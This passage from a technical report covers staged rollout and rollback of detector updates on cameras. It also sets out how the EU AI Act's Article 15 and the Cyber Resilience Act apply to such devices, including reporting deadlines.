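A new detector should first run in shadow mode, scoring inputs and logging the results while the old detector still makes the decisions. If the device can't run both on every frame, the new one can score every tenth frame. The operator then activates the new detector on a few devices, chosen to cover every hardware version and type of site, and later on larger groups.

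Each group has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Ten cameras from the fleet above normally raise 30 false alarms a day. If the new detector doubled that to 60, the operator would notice on the first day. But a 20% rise would mean 36 alarms, and an unchanged detector raises at least that many about one day in six. With 100 cameras, the same rise would mean 360 alarms instead of 300, and an unchanged detector would raise at least that many less than once in 1,000 days.

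A gradual release reveals almost nothing about missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and a missed one raises no alarm. The new detector therefore has to pass the adaptive test before any device receives it.

To make the update reversible, the device keeps the old version in a second storage area. After installing the new one, it runs a short self-test with stored harmless and adversarial inputs. If the test fails, or the device can't contact the operator within a set time, it goes back to the old version. Going back conflicts with the earlier advice to reject old versions, which may have known weaknesses. A practical compromise is to allow only the previous version, and only until the operator confirms the new one. To reverse an update after that, the operator can sign the old detector again under a new version number.

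Some devices will be offline during the release and reconnect months later. The operator can use the model hashes in the logs to see which devices still run the old detector.

### What European law requires

The most relevant European laws are the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses of AI, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software. In December 2026, only the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties apply to the security of these products.

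| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15: AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

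**Article 15 of the AI Act** requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions must state the system's accuracy, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, it must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical limits, so a builder has to justify figures like those in the acceptance table.

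*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ from the training data. Article 15 of the Act covers both, so a builder needs evidence from ordinary inputs as well as from attacks.

Not every product in this report would count as high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, but police use alone doesn't make a plate reader high-risk. The builder has to compare its purpose with the specific uses listed. The European Union took machinery, which can include delivery robots, out of Article 15's direct scope and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

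The European Union's **Cyber Resilience Act** applies more widely, to most products that connect to a device or network, including apps. It excludes medical devices and motor vehicles that have their own rules. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess risks, protect software and settings against unauthorized changes, record security-related activity and keep essential functions available during denial-of-service attacks. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they must send security updates separately from new features. This is a good reason to update a camera's detector separately from its plate reader, which also makes a sudden change in alarms easier to trace.

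The reporting duties already cover products sold before the main rules apply. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. These duties continue after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* page.

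A manufacturer may struggle to decide whether a driver's printed pattern counts as an exploited vulnerability, since the driver has not broken into anything. Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain. The logs should at least let the manufacturer identify within a day which devices and model versions the pattern affects.

A connected high-risk product can fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act, it also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act now contains the same rule. The rule does not cover accuracy and robustness, so the builder still needs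 separate evidence for those.
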